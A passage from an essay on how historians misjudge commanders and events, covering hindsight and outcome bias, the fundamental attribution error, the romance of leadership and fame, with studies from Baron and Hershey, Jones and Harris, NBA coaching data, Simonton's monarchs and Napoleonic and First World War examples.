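|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the diplomats' markings | 770 | 17 | 2.2% | 10.1% |
| Machine-learning model | 200 | 27 | 13.5% | 16.1% |

Only about one cable in 1,900 was historic. The score's picks were about 40 times as likely to be historic as a random cable, and the model's picks were about 260 times as likely. The score also worked well when tested on equal numbers of historic and ordinary cables. So the diplomats' markings did contain information about what would matter, but historic cables were so rare that even useful markings produced mostly false alarms.

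A historian who starts from the official volumes will find 17 cables from 1979 that the score marked as important, and the diplomats who sent them may look farsighted. He won't see the other 753, which were false alarms, unless he goes back to the archive. Tolstoy complained about this when he said that historians remember only the hints that came true.

The methods also missed most of what later seemed important. The model gave a very low rating to one historic cable from a review of the State Department's policy against hiring gay people. The cable was unclassified and looked like routine administration. Scholars now see it as part of the history of gay rights, which few diplomats in the 1970s would have considered foreign policy.

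However, the diplomats never made these predictions; the researchers inferred them from the cables' markings. A diplomat may mark a cable "secret" because it is delicate, even if it isn't momentous. The highest-scoring false alarms were reports of sensitive contacts with foreign leaders.

The official volumes are also an imperfect list of what mattered. Their editors could hardly have read all two million cables, and they may have printed only a few of the many about one negotiation. Risi and Sharma's team found that 83 of the model's 173 false alarms were about the same subjects as its correct picks. Counting all 83 as correct would raise precision to 55%, but the model would still have missed 141 of the 168 historic cables.

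The test was easier than real prediction in two ways. The researchers set each method's cut-off wherever it gave the best results on the test cables. The model was also trained on choices that historians made decades later, which nobody in 1979 could have seen. But it had only the information in the cables, while Danto's chronicler knows everything.

Risi, Sharma and their colleagues conclude that Danto was "substantively correct". Their results suggest that people are poor at telling which events will become historic. But Danto's argument was about logic, and it would hold even if the model had identified every historic cable. A diplomat in 1979 could have guessed that a message would become famous, but the message wasn't famous yet.

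### Causes that only later observers can see

Some historians and philosophers reply that choosing facts by the ending is legitimate. *A Note On History As Narrative* (1967), a critical reply to Danto and others, argues that every explanation works this way to some extent, because the thing to be explained helps determine which facts are relevant. A fire investigator, for example, begins with a burnt house and looks for things that start fires, and no one considers her biased for ignoring facts unrelated to the fire.

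The same article argues that history is more than a sequence of human actions, because background conditions can be crucial without being part of the story. This point applies well to battle histories, since grain supplies and bad roads are harder to turn into a scene than a general giving a signal from a hill.

A later observer may also know more about causes than anyone who was there. *What did Danto show?* gives two reasons for this. Sometimes the relevant facts don't exist yet, as with the length of the war that began in 1618. In other cases the facts exist, but nobody has the concepts to understand them. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours examining rocks in a Welsh valley and missed the plain signs that a glacier had shaped it. Darwin recognised them only years later.

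Typhus in Napoleon's 1812 campaign is a military example. French army doctors saw their soldiers' fevers but did not know that lice spread typhus, which Charles Nicolle demonstrated in 1909. A modern historian who says that lice helped to destroy Napoleon's army therefore gives a cause that no witness could have named. The historian would be backshadowing only if he blamed Napoleon for not getting rid of the lice.

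*What did Danto show?* also argues that historians need no special theory of explanation for such cases. They can apply an ordinary counterfactual theory, such as the philosopher James Woodward's, to the events of 1618 or 1812 as well as to yesterday's, although they may have to wait before they know which questions to ask.

Van den Akker thinks that evidence can't settle some of what historians say. He discusses a book by the historian Glenda Sluga, who argues that the modern international order began at the end of the Napoleonic wars. Evidence can confirm or refute the claim that salons run by women influenced diplomacy in those years. But he holds that no evidence can prove what the salons meant for the birth of an international order, because their meaning depends on a view of the whole period that only the whole book can justify. Historians accept or reject that view by comparing it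 with rival views.

He may be right about large interpretations of that kind. But an admirer of Napoleon can't use this defence for the claim that Napoleon's plan won Austerlitz, because that claim is about what would have happened with a different plan, and evidence can count for or against it.

### How to test a causal story

Historians can make a story fit by collecting only the facts that agree with it. To test the story, they have to work out what else would be true if it were right, and then check whether it is.

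The story that Kutuzov's patience ruined Napoleon's army implies that most of the ruin came after he took command at the end of August 1812. But Napoleon had only about 130,000 of his original 450,000 men with him at Borodino, Kutuzov's first battle of the campaign, so more than 300,000 had already left the main army. Many of them were alive, guarding towns or fighting further north and south, and a historian would have to subtract them from the losses. The rest had died, deserted or fallen ill while Barclay was in charge, so Kutuzov can't take credit for them.

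It also helps to ask whether the story would have explained the opposite result. Suppose a writer credits a victory to the general's boldness, but would have blamed a defeat on the same behaviour and called it rashness. This explanation fits either result equally well, so the victory is no evidence for it. A rival story that fits only one of the two results deserves more belief if that result occurs, because the other result would have contradicted it.

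Kahneman proposed the stricter test of whether the explanation would have made the event predictable. This is too strict for single causes. The ammunition wagon that exploded at Marengo probably helped to break the Austrian column, though nobody could have predicted the explosion. But the test suits explanations based on a general's skill, because skill should persist. Someone who credits Napoleon's victory at Marengo to skill should be willing, before counting his later victories, to write down how many there ought to be.

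## Outcome bias: judging a decision by its result

*Outcome bias* is rating the same decision as better or worse because of how it turned out, when the result adds no relevant information. A historian could estimate the odds of an attack correctly, tell its story fairly, and still think better of the general because he won. Hindsight bias can contribute to outcome bias, since a plan that looks safer in retrospect also looks wiser. But people can show outcome bias even when they know the exact odds. To isolate it, researchers have to tell people the odds and vary only the result.

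### Operations, gambles and decks of cards

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments with undergraduates that tested whether people judge a decision by its result. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead, and the operation succeeded. The students also saw the same case elsewhere in the questionnaire, except that the man died.

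The rating scale ran from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) through 0 (the decision and its opposite are equally good) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Baron and Hershey reminded the students to judge the quality of the thinking behind each decision.

| Decision | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Physician chooses heart surgery | 0.85 | −0.05 |
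| Patient chooses heart surgery | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Physician chooses liver surgery | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Patient chooses liver surgery | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| Physician orders a worthless test, then treats anyway | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| Physician picks one of two equally good tests, which indicates disease A | −0.07 | −1.30 |
| Physician picks one of two equally good tests, which indicates disease B | −0.22 | −1.35 |

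On average, the students rated the successful version 0.7 points higher. The design probably shrank the effect, because every student saw both versions, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

The cases with two equally good tests are useful because they have a right answer, which is 0. The students' answers were close to 0 when the treatment worked and well below 0 when it failed, so the bad result misled them more than the good one did.

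Baron and Hershey suspected that a patient's death makes people pay more attention to the arguments against operating. In their second experiment, 41 students rated similar decisions and how much each argument mattered. The outcome affected their ratings of all the decisions, but it changed how much weight they gave the arguments only when a physician had chosen surgery. Attention can therefore explain only part of the bias.

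A student might still suspect that a physician knew something the questionnaire left out. The third experiment used gambles to rule this out. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. The students were to assume that a fair roulette wheel decided the outcome and that the man knew no more than they did. They rated his choice to gamble 7.5 on the 60-point scale when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

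Baron and Hershey also described a man who took the safe $200 and then learned what the gamble would have paid. The students rated his choice 15.1 if he would have lost and 9.3 if he would have won, so the gamble's result affected their judgment even though he had not taken it.

Another objection is that people may use "bad decision" as shorthand for a decision that ended badly. In their fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey therefore asked 29 students to predict how competent the physician would be in future, and told them that other staff always performed the operation. They counted only ratings from students who said the result should not affect that rating. These students still rated the decision 2.9 points higher on the 60-point scale after a success, and the physician's competence 3.4 points higher on a 100-point scale. Both gaps are small, and the students gave the same competence rating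 to both versions in 62% of the pairs.

In the last experiment, the better decision maker lost. Each of the 111 students in Baron's class on thinking and decision making imagined that another student was choosing decks of cards for both of them, with a red card paying each of them $20. The ordinary deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the mystery deck. In one version, the other student drew a red card from the mystery deck, put it back, and switched to the ordinary deck for the second draw. This was a mistake, because the red card had raised the chance of drawing another from the mystery deck, to about two in three if every mix was equally likely at the start. In another version, the student drew a black card first, so switching was right.

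The student who switched wrongly won both times, and 13 people became more willing to let her choose for them again, while one became less willing. The student who switched correctly lost both times, and three people became more willing, while 12 became less so. Most of the rest did not change their minds.

Few of the students defended judging by results. Baron and Hershey asked eight people in the first experiment whether the result should have counted, and seven said no. Four of the eight said they had ignored it, but all four had, on average, rated decisions higher when they turned out well. In the fourth experiment, some students who thought the result should count treated luck as a personal trait, and one wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

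### Repeating the heart operation with 692 people

Twenty students are too few to measure the size of an effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) publicly registered their plans and then repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people online, in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Each person read only one version, just as someone reading about a battle learns only one ending.

On the same scale from −3 to 3, people gave the decision 1.78 on average if the patient lived and 0.68 if he died. The effect was *d* = 1.10 when the physician had decided and 0.77 when the patient had. These effects are two to three times the average that Guilbault and colleagues found for hindsight bias. But they come from a single case, and just before rating the decision people had to answer questions about the story, including whether the operation had succeeded. Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge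 that these questions may have exaggerated the effect.

Participants also held the decision maker more responsible after a success (6.0 out of 7) than after a failure (5.5), and they were slightly more inclined to think that most people would have made the same choice.

The 2023 replication differs sharply from the original on whether results should count when judging a decision. Most of its participants said they should, with average answers between 4.1 and 4.5 out of 5. Only 44 said they should not, and they still rated the successful decision higher than the unsuccessful one, at 1.71 compared with 0.96.

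Most people may be deliberately applying a different standard from decision theorists. However, they answered this question after rating the decision, so some may have been defending their ratings. They may also have assumed that a physician knows things about his patient that a short description leaves out, which would make the result a reasonable clue. As this explanation predicts, the effect was larger in both studies when a physician made the decision than when the patient did, although some people in the replication objected to a physician making the choice at all. The assumption about physicians can't explain why students marked a man down for losing at roulette.

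### Basketball coaches after a one-point game

Unlike students rating imaginary physicians, professional coaches have something to lose by being wrong. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2015) examined how coaches in the NBA, the American professional basketball league, changed their teams after narrow wins and narrow losses.

In Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, Price explains that the study focused on narrow games because a team that wins by one point is about as good as a team that loses by one. In data from more than 20,000 games, narrow winners and narrow losers had won almost the same share of their previous five games and went on to win almost the same share of their next five. A coach therefore learns very little from whether his team narrowly won or lost. Yet coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than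 after a close win.

The economists also looked at free throws, which players take unguarded from a fixed line. A coach can't control how well his opponents shoot them, and betting markets can't predict which team will be luckier. But when the opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change his starters for the next game. This effect is small, but it would be zero if coaches ignored luck.

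The changes probably did harm. *Moral victories might spare you losing again*, a news item from the economists' university, BYU, reports their estimate that hasty adjustments led to about one extra loss per team each season. Coaches also changed too little after narrowly winning games they should have won easily.

*Replication* (2023) found the same pattern again in the NBA, and also in women's professional basketball, college basketball and professional American football, though in some cases it had weakened over time.

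A coach might know that a one-point loss means little and still change his line-up, because he expects the owner to fire him if he seems to be doing nothing. In that case, the owner has the bias and the coach is responding to it sensibly. The study can't distinguish this from bias in the coach himself. A general who answers to a king or a newspaper faces similar pressure.

### Officers judging officers

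Experiments with soldiers have found outcome bias too. In *Either a medal or a corporal*, Lipshitz (1989) gave officers of the Israel Defense Forces four versions of one military case. The commander either obeyed his orders or disobeyed them to do what the situation required, and either succeeded or failed. The officers thought the successful decisions were better justified and better reasoned, and they thought more highly of the commanders who made them.

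Lipshitz and Barak (1995), in *Hindsight wisdom: Outcome knowledge and the evaluation of decisions*, again tested Israeli officers, using two cases, and found that failures affected their judgments more than successes did. The outcome also affected how much the officers thought the commander had caused it.

The bias also has legal consequences. International law requires investigators to judge an attack by what the commander knew when he ordered it, rather than by how many civilians died. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, tested whether people can do this. One of their three cases was based on a 2009 air strike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, on two fuel trucks that the Taliban had stolen. Up to 142 people died, most of them civilians. Prosecutors cleared the German officers who had called for the strike, because the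 officers had not known civilians were there.

*How do you judge tough military decisions?* (Furze, 2019) describes an experiment in which some participants read that civilians had died and others read that none had, with all other facts the same. Australian officers, students in Melbourne, and Israeli students with and without combat experience all showed some outcome bias. The Israelis who had been in combat showed the least, and the Australian officers also showed fairly little. Field experience may therefore reduce the bias, though students who have served in combat can differ from other students in many other ways.

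### When a result is fair evidence

Results are sometimes relevant to judging a decision. Baron and Hershey distinguish information that only the decision maker had from information the judge also has. The result should change the judge's opinion of the decision only if the decision maker may have known something the judge does not, because the result is then a clue to what the decision maker knew.

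Suppose a commander attacks when observers think he has a 30% chance of winning. Whether this is reckless depends on how bad defeat would be and what else he could do, because a surrounded army may have no better option. But if the observers know everything he knew, they should judge his decision the same way whether he wins or loses. After a win, they might conclude that their estimate was too low, but he deserves no credit for the better odds unless he had reason to know about them.

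Now suppose there is a 20% chance that he had *private information*, unknown to the observers, that made success 70% likely. For example, a deserter might have told him that the enemy was out of powder. Among 100 such attacks, we should expect the following.

| | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 commanders with private information | 14 | 6 |
| 80 commanders without it | 24 | 56 |

Of the 38 winners, 14 had private information, so a win raises the chance that the commander had it from 20% to about 37%. Of the 62 losers, six had it, so a loss lowers the chance to about 10%. The observers should think somewhat better of the winner's decision, but he probably still attacked without private information.

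Clausewitz argued that a result can reveal what only a gifted general saw, which fits this calculation if we count insight as private information. But a victory is only partial evidence of such insight. The strength of that evidence depends on how often generals who attack against the apparent odds have seen something others missed.

### The lucky gambler's reputation

Kahneman argued in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that judging by results brings undeserved rewards to generals and entrepreneurs who take crazy gambles and win. He wrote that people credit them with foresight and see the sensible people who doubted them as timid.

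The invented figures support him, since someone who credits all 38 winners with foresight will be wrong about 24 of them, or 63%. Baron and Hershey's experiment with the safe $200 supports his claim about the doubters, since people thought less of the man's caution when they learned that the gamble would have won.

A defender of commanders can dispute the 20% figure. A sane general rarely attacks with an apparent 30% chance of winning unless he has private information, so the attack suggests that he has some. If 60 of the 100 commanders had private information, 42 of them would win, along with 12 of the other 40. About 78% of the winners would then deserve their reputation for foresight, and Kahneman's complaint would apply only to the rest.

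Historians can often find out what a particular commander knew, which is better than arguing about this percentage. Napoleon had private information at Austerlitz because he had deliberately made his right flank look weak, so the victory is fair evidence for his judgment. At Marengo he was wrong about Melas, so the victory should not raise historians' opinion of his decision to send Desaix away.

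Recklessness may not help a commander's reputation, even if lucky gamblers get too much praise. A commander who attacks with a 30% chance of winning will lose seven times out of ten, and people who judge by results will blame him. The gamble improves his reputation on average only if a win raises it more than 2⅓ times as much as a loss lowers it. The officers in Lipshitz and Barak's study reacted more strongly to failure than to success, which makes that condition less likely to hold. It could still hold for a general who expects to lose his command anyway, or who cares more about a small chance of lasting fame than about a large chance of disgrace.

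Inbar Levy, one of the legal scholars who tested the air-strike cases, told Furze that people take fewer risks when they know others will judge them in hindsight, and that commanders may become afraid to make risky decisions. Judging by results could therefore make most serving officers too cautious, even as it leads people to celebrate too many reckless commanders from the past who happened to succeed.

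### Institutions that cannot see the reasoning

A ministry of war has to promote some commanders, and it may know little about why each one attacked. If it promotes at random from the 100 commanders, 20% of those it promotes will have had private information. If it promotes only winners, 37% will. So a ministry that can't find out their reasons is right to prefer winners, even though most of them were lucky.

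Baron and Hershey accept this reasoning. They say that judging by results can be appropriate when the judge has little other useful information, especially when decision makers have a motive to lie about what they knew. A beaten general can easily write a memorandum justifying his attack, but he will find it harder to hide the loss of his guns. They also note that severe harm can be a clue to negligence, and that punishing people more for worse consequences may set clearer precedents. A general who expects the ministry to judge him by results also has a reason to test the ford and count his cartridges, precautions that an inspector in the capital might never check.

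Six of the 62 officers who lost had attacked for good reasons and were unlucky, but the ministry will pass them over or dismiss them. It will also learn little from its victories if it never asks how close they came to being defeats. Baron and Hershey remark that people don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well. The basketball coaches made the same mistake when they left their teams unchanged after a narrow win.

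A ministry could do better than judging generals only by results if it collected each general's plan before the battle and had someone grade it before news of the outcome arrived. Aiyer and colleagues mention a 2016 study by Ovul Sezer and others in which people showed less outcome bias when they first had to consider the decision maker's intentions. Reading the plan first would serve a similar purpose.

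Secrecy and haste often make this impossible during a war. But historians writing afterwards have more time and can read papers the ministry never saw, so they have less excuse for judging generals by their results.

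## Attribution error: how an army's result becomes its leader's achievement

When people say that Napoleon beat the Austrians at Marengo, they don't mean that he did it alone. Concluding from the victory that he was a genius takes two steps. The first credits the commander with what his army did, and the second treats what he did as a sign of a lasting trait. *Attribution error*, which means giving too much weight to a person's traits and too little to the situation when explaining a result, can affect both steps. Psychologists have mostly studied the second, beginning with a case in which the person had at least performed the act himself.

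### Essays written to order

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short exam answer about Fidel Castro's Cuba and asked them to estimate what its writer really thought of Castro. Some students read that the writer had been free to choose a side, and others read that the instructor had assigned him one. Their estimates depended strongly on which side he argued, even when they had read that he had no choice.

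Some students may not have noticed the instruction or believed it, so the researchers ran a second experiment. This time the text was a speech for a college debate, and the team's adviser had either assigned the side or let the debater choose. The table gives the average estimate of the debater's attitude, on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him).

| | Speech for Castro | Speech against Castro |
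|---|---|---|
| Debater chose the side | 57.7 | 22.9 |
| Adviser assigned the side | 41.3 | 23.7 |

The two figures in the bottom row differ by 17.6 points, about half the gap for speeches whose side the debater had chosen. They would be about equal if the students had ignored the assigned speeches. The students understood that the debater had little choice. Those who read the assigned speech for Castro rated the debater's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Some students first had to write an assigned speech themselves, but this made no consistent difference to their estimates.

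The third experiment used tape recordings about racial segregation, and the speaker received a list of ready-made arguments. On a scale from 15 to 105, where higher scores meant more opposition, a northerner told to oppose segregation scored 89.5 and one told to defend it scored 59.7.

In 1977 the psychologist Lee Ross used the term *fundamental attribution error* for the tendency to underestimate how much situations control behaviour and overestimate how much traits do. The same year he, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz published an experiment closer to a commander's situation. They assigned students at random to ask or answer quiz questions, and the questioners made up hard questions from whatever they knew. The contestants missed most of them, and observers rated the questioners as much more knowledgeable. The observers knew about the roles but did not allow enough for the questioners'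 advantage.

Readers could reasonably have let an assigned speech shift their estimate of the debater's own opinion slightly. Jones and Harris pointed out that the debater still chose his own arguments, and a convincing defence of Castro may come more easily to someone who half believes it. Suppose that 20 of 100 students favour Castro and an adviser tells all 100 to defend him. If 18 of the 20 supporters and 48 of the other 80 write a convincing speech, 18 of the 66 convincing speeches come from supporters. A convincing speech therefore raises the chance that its writer favours Castro from 20% to 27%.

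The students' ratings are harder to defend in another comparison. Some students read a balanced speech by a debater whose adviser had told him to attack Castro. He had resisted his instructions, which suggests sympathy for Castro. Others read a speech by a debater who had defended Castro on instructions, which is weaker evidence of his own views. Yet students rated the two men's attitudes to Castro almost the same, at about 41. Jones and Harris concluded that readers gave too little weight to the instructions, although only about 15 students judged each kind of speech.

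A general's situation can determine what he does almost as firmly as a debating adviser's instructions determine which side a debater argues. Nearly any general will attack a much smaller army trapped against a river, so the attack is little evidence of how bold he is.

### What later psychologists dispute

The essay result has held up well. Over more than 20 years of classroom repetitions at Carleton College in Minnesota, students rated writers assigned to argue for a position significantly differently from writers assigned to argue against it. Psychologists disagree more about the cause. Carleton College's *Factors Possibly Contributing to Findings of Correspondence Bias* lists several possibilities, including what students assume the experiment is for. A student whose teacher hands him an essay and asks what the writer believes may reasonably think the essay is supposed to help him answer.

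Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, propose four mechanisms, and each could affect a reader of military history:

- The reader may not know about the situation, for example that the enemy had run out of cartridges.
- He may know about it but underestimate how much men without cartridges will do to avoid a fight.
- His knowledge of the situation may colour what he sees. If he expects a strong army to attack boldly, he may see boldness in an ordinary advance.
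- He may start by assuming that the general was brilliant, then make some allowance for the situation but not enough.

Psychologists also long taught that people explain other people's behaviour by traits and their own by circumstances, but this claim has held up much less well. Malle and Knobe quote textbooks and reviews that call the difference "pervasive" and "firmly established", then report Malle's 2006 meta-analysis of 173 studies, which found an average effect between −0.015 and 0.095, close to zero. This doesn't refute Jones and Harris, who never compared how writers and readers explained the same essay. But it removes a reason to hope that generals' memoirs will correct the public's mistakes. Malle found the expected difference for bad events but the opposite for good ones, which people were more inclined than observers to credit to their own traits. A general writing about his victories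 is therefore unlikely to credit circumstances such as the weather.

Malle also objects to sorting all explanations into traits and situations. People usually explain a deliberate act by the person's reasons, as in "Napoleon sent Desaix south because he thought Melas was escaping". The explanation describes neither Napoleon's character nor his surroundings, and a historian needs this kind of explanation to judge the decision.

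An article from the Goethe-Institut points out that explaining behaviour by traits is sometimes right. A general who attacks in campaign after campaign when most others would wait is probably bold. The error is to infer boldness from an attack that any general would have made.

### Descriptions that follow the score

People who credit a victory to the general's character often rely on descriptions of him by others who already knew he had won. Knowing the result can influence those descriptions.

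In 1975 the organisational psychologist Barry Staw asked small groups of students to forecast a company's results from its financial data. He then told some groups that they had done well and others that they had done badly, regardless of how they had done. Members who thought they had succeeded described their group as more united, more motivated and better at communicating. McElroy, Chacko and Downey extended the experiment to take account of groups' histories in *Attribution of the 'causes' of performance* (1979). They summarise Staw's experiment as showing that fictitious reports can change how members see the way their own group works.

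Staw's result was a problem for researchers who had been asking successful and unsuccessful teams to describe themselves and treating the differences as causes of success. If successful teams say they are united, their unity may have helped them, or their success may have made them feel united. *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance*, a review that pools earlier studies, contains some evidence of both. It reports a small but reliable overall link between unity and performance, which was weaker when experimenters created the unity than when researchers relied on members' own impressions. We should expect this difference if success improves people's impressions of their group, but unity created in a laboratory may also be too feeble to have much effect.

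Like Staw's students, officers who describe their headquarters after a battle have already been told how their group did, though the officers' results are real. If historians find that winning staffs were harmonious and losing ones quarrelled, they need letters written before the battle to tell whether the harmony came first. The Russian headquarters in 1812 quarrelled for months, but its army still won the campaign.

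The *halo effect* is the tendency to let one overall impression affect judgments of separate qualities. Edward Thorndike named it in 1920 after studying how army officers rated their men. Officers who thought well of a man tended to rate him highly for intelligence, physique, leadership and character, though such different qualities are unlikely to go together so consistently.

Phil Rosenzweig, a professor of management, applied the idea to companies in *The Halo Effect* (2007). One of his main examples is the networking equipment maker Cisco. When its shares were near their peak in 2000, journalists praised it for listening to customers and buying other companies skilfully. After the shares collapsed, journalists called it arrogant towards customers and careless in its purchases. Tolstoy had noticed critics doing the same to Napoleon's orders before and after Borodino. Rosenzweig's more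 serious complaint is about business research that looks for the secrets of successful firms in press articles and interviews with managers. Collecting more of these sources won't help if the firms' success has already influenced them.

Cisco may really have got worse, or its faults may have mattered only once customers stopped buying. Rosenzweig suggests using measures that don't depend on knowing the result. For an army, a historian might count how many orders arrived on time or how many men were still with their regiments after a week's march, instead of asking whether the general inspired confidence.

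### Larger results and larger leaders

Meindl, Ehrlich and Dukerich argued in 1985 that people have a romantic view of leadership and use it to make sense of organisations that are too complex to understand. They examined press coverage and academic interest in leadership, and ran three experiments. Hammond, Schyns and colleagues (2023) write in *The Romance of Leadership* that the 1985 study suggested people romanticise leaders most when results are extremely good or bad. Spector's *Lee Iacocca and the Romance of Transformational Leadership* gives the example of Iacocca, who became a folk hero in the 1980s after the American car maker Chrysler recovered under his management, although the government had guaranteed its loans and its workers had accepted lower pay.

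It can be right to credit leaders more for extreme results. Suppose that leaders account for a tenth of the variation in companies' profits and everything else accounts for the rest, and that the two parts are independent and follow bell curves. If one company makes $10 million more than average, the best guess is that its leader contributed $1 million of that. If another makes $100 million more than average, the best guess is $10 million. The second leader deserves ten times as much credit as the first, but each deserves credit for only a tenth of the extra profit. It would be a mistake to raise the second leader's share to half because the result is spectacular.

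An admirer of great commanders could reply that ability may not follow a bell curve. If most generals are much alike but one in a thousand is enormously better, those rare generals will produce a disproportionate share of the most extraordinary results, and their share should rise with the size of the result. Whether people romanticise leaders therefore depends partly on how much leaders differ in ability, which has to be measured separately.

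Some experiments avoid this difficulty by telling people that the leader makes no difference. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Jörg Felfe and others in which people especially inclined to romanticise leaders favoured projects whose leaders seemed likely to succeed, even in unfavourable circumstances. They did so even when the experimenters said that the project's success did not depend on its leader.

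But another well-known part of the theory has failed a serious test. In 1987 Meindl and Ehrlich gave 111 business students a fact sheet about a company. Every version contained the same financial results, but each emphasised a different cause: the leadership, the employees, the market or government regulation. Students who read about the leadership thought the company more profitable and less risky. Hammond and colleagues first ran two studies that followed this experiment as closely as they could, though they had to write a new fact sheet because the original was unpublished. They then ran two more with a wider range of people, with male and female leaders, and with failures as well as successes. Taken together, the four studies did not support the original finding.

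These failures don't show that people judge leaders' influence correctly. Meindl and Ehrlich claimed that crediting a leader makes the result look better, whereas the 1985 paper was about who gets the credit. A reader can give Napoleon far too much credit for Austerlitz without overestimating the size of the victory.

### How kings become famous

Tolstoy called great men labels that give a name to an event and have hardly any connection with it. The American psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested a version of this idea on rulers. In what he called the *eponymic theory*, a ruler becomes famous because his name is a handy label for the events of his time, whatever he was like.

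In *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of summaries of his own papers, Simonton describes a 1984 study of 342 hereditary monarchs in Europe. Monarchs are useful for studying this error because most inherited their position, while generals usually have to earn promotion. The number of notable events during a monarch's reign accounted for about two thirds of the variance in fame, a correlation of about 0.8, which is very high for a study of people. Good and bad events counted about equally. Events the monarch could largely control counted about as much as those he could hardly control, so a famine might add as much to a king's fame as a treaty he had negotiated.

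Simonton found a similar pattern among 38 American presidents. He could predict about 75% of the variance in their rated greatness from their years in office, how many of those were years of war, the number of assassination attempts they survived, their scandals, and what they had published before becoming president. At least one of these predictors, surviving assassination attempts, is poor evidence of statesmanship.

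Personal qualities did matter to the monarchs' fame. The monarchs Simonton assessed as most intelligent tended to be the most famous, though the relation was J-shaped rather than linear. Morality had a U-shaped relation with fame, so very good and very wicked monarchs were better known than those in between. Able leaders also stayed on the throne longer. Simonton therefore endorsed only a version of the eponymic theory that allows for the influence of intellect and character.

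Tolstoy's opponents can also question what the two thirds means. An energetic king may start wars, found universities and sign treaties, so the events of his reign may be partly his work. The length of the reign did not account for the number of events, so the ruler's own activity is one possible explanation. The sources may also overlap, so if historians write more about kings who interest them, those kings will have more recorded events and become more famous. The best evidence for Tolstoy's side is that controllable and uncontrollable events had equal weight, because a king's energy can't explain why famines would make him famous.

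Fame also differs from a reputation for skill, since people remember some kings for losing. People who take fame as a sign of a great mind make the mistake for which Simonton criticised the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who had treated eminence as nearly equivalent to intellectual genius. In an earlier study of the same number of monarchs, Simonton found that intelligence seemed to pass down royal families by inheritance, while fame seemed to pass down through the example of relatives. Simonton (1987) adds that intelligent monarchs tended to be more distinguished as political leaders, so fame was somewhat related to intelligence but a poor substitute for measuring it.

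### One name on the orders

It is easier to give one person the credit in an army than in most organisations. Each officer acts on orders from above, so every successful attack can look like the result of the top commander's decision. Marshal Soult's divisions climbed the Pratzen Heights at Austerlitz on Napoleon's orders, but reaching the summit also depended on thousands of choices by colonels and sergeants. General histories credit Napoleon with the order and rarely mention those choices.

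A commander often does not even write his own orders. Staff officers collect the reports, plan the routes and timetables, draft the instructions and send them out in his name. The Prussian field marshal Blücher was unusually frank about this. When Oxford gave him an honorary doctorate in 1814, he is supposed to have said that it should make his chief of staff, Gneisenau, an apothecary, since Gneisenau prepared the pills that he administered.

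Paul von Hindenburg got much of the credit for the German victory at Tannenberg in August 1914, although the operation was under way before he arrived. Two Russian armies were invading East Prussia, and the German commander, Maximilian von Prittwitz, talked of retreating behind the Vistula. His staff, including the operations officer Max Hoffmann, persuaded him to move troops south against one of the Russian armies instead. The high command had already lost patience with Prittwitz and replaced him with Hindenburg, a retired general of 66, with Erich Ludendorff as the new chief of staff. When they arrived on 23 August, the troops were already moving, and Ludendorff had sent similar orders ahead. Within about a week the Germans had destroyed the Russian Second Army. Hindenburg became a national hero and, in 1925, president of Germany. Hoffmann is said to have belittled Hindenburg's role by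 showing visitors where he had slept before, during and after the battle.

Hoffmann's joke is a little unfair to Hindenburg. The Germans planned to attack one Russian army while another stood behind them, and someone had to be willing to go through with it. By some accounts, Hindenburg steadied Ludendorff when Ludendorff's nerve failed. If so, Hindenburg had a commander effect, perhaps a large one, but it came from his calm, and the public also credited him with the plan.

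Formal responsibility strengthens the habit of attributing an army's result to its leader. An army appoints one person to answer for the result, which gives people an obvious person to praise or blame. The evening before the Normandy landings in 1944, General Eisenhower drafted a statement in case they failed. In it he took all the blame himself, even though a storm could have wrecked the landings.

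### Responsible without causing it alone

Eisenhower was right to accept responsibility, and this suggests a defence of giving commanders the credit. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the different meanings of "responsible" with a story about a sea captain. The captain was responsible for the safety of his ship because that was his job. When the ship sank, he insisted the winter storms were responsible, meaning they had caused the loss. A court could still hold him responsible, meaning he had to answer for it. Likewise, a commander can rightly answer for a result he only partly caused, or hardly caused at all.

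It would be unfair to hold a commander responsible only for defeats. When people argued about who had won the Battle of the Marne in 1914, Joseph Joffre, who had commanded the French army there, supposedly said that he knew who would have lost it. If Joffre would have been blamed for a defeat, he had some claim to credit for the victory, even though the result depended largely on other men.

A commander's defenders can argue that much of what his subordinates do is also his achievement. Napoleon chose many of his marshals, trained the army that marched to Austerlitz and decided which of Berthier's drafts to send. Delegating well is part of a commander's work. A historian who denies commanders credit for everything others physically did would leave even good commanders with none.

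Giving credit to one person does not always mean taking it from another. Suppose that the French would have lost Marengo without Desaix's division, without Kellermann's charge, or without Napoleon's order recalling Desaix. Then the victory depended wholly on each of the three. The shares add up to 300%, which is odd only if credit is a fixed amount that people have to divide. So Napoleon's critics can prove that Desaix saved the army at five o'clock without proving that Napoleon contributed nothing.

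A commander's formal responsibility for a victory can't establish his ability. Whoever held the chief command would have been responsible for the army's victory, whether he was gifted or ordinary, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and his responsibility is no evidence of genius. Choosing good marshals or recalling a division in time may be evidence, if an ordinary general would have been less likely to do it.

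## Luck and selection: how many great records chance produces

People usually call a general great only after a series of victories. But if hundreds of ordinary generals are fighting, a few will probably win every time by luck. To judge a great record, a historian needs to know how many such records luck alone would have produced.

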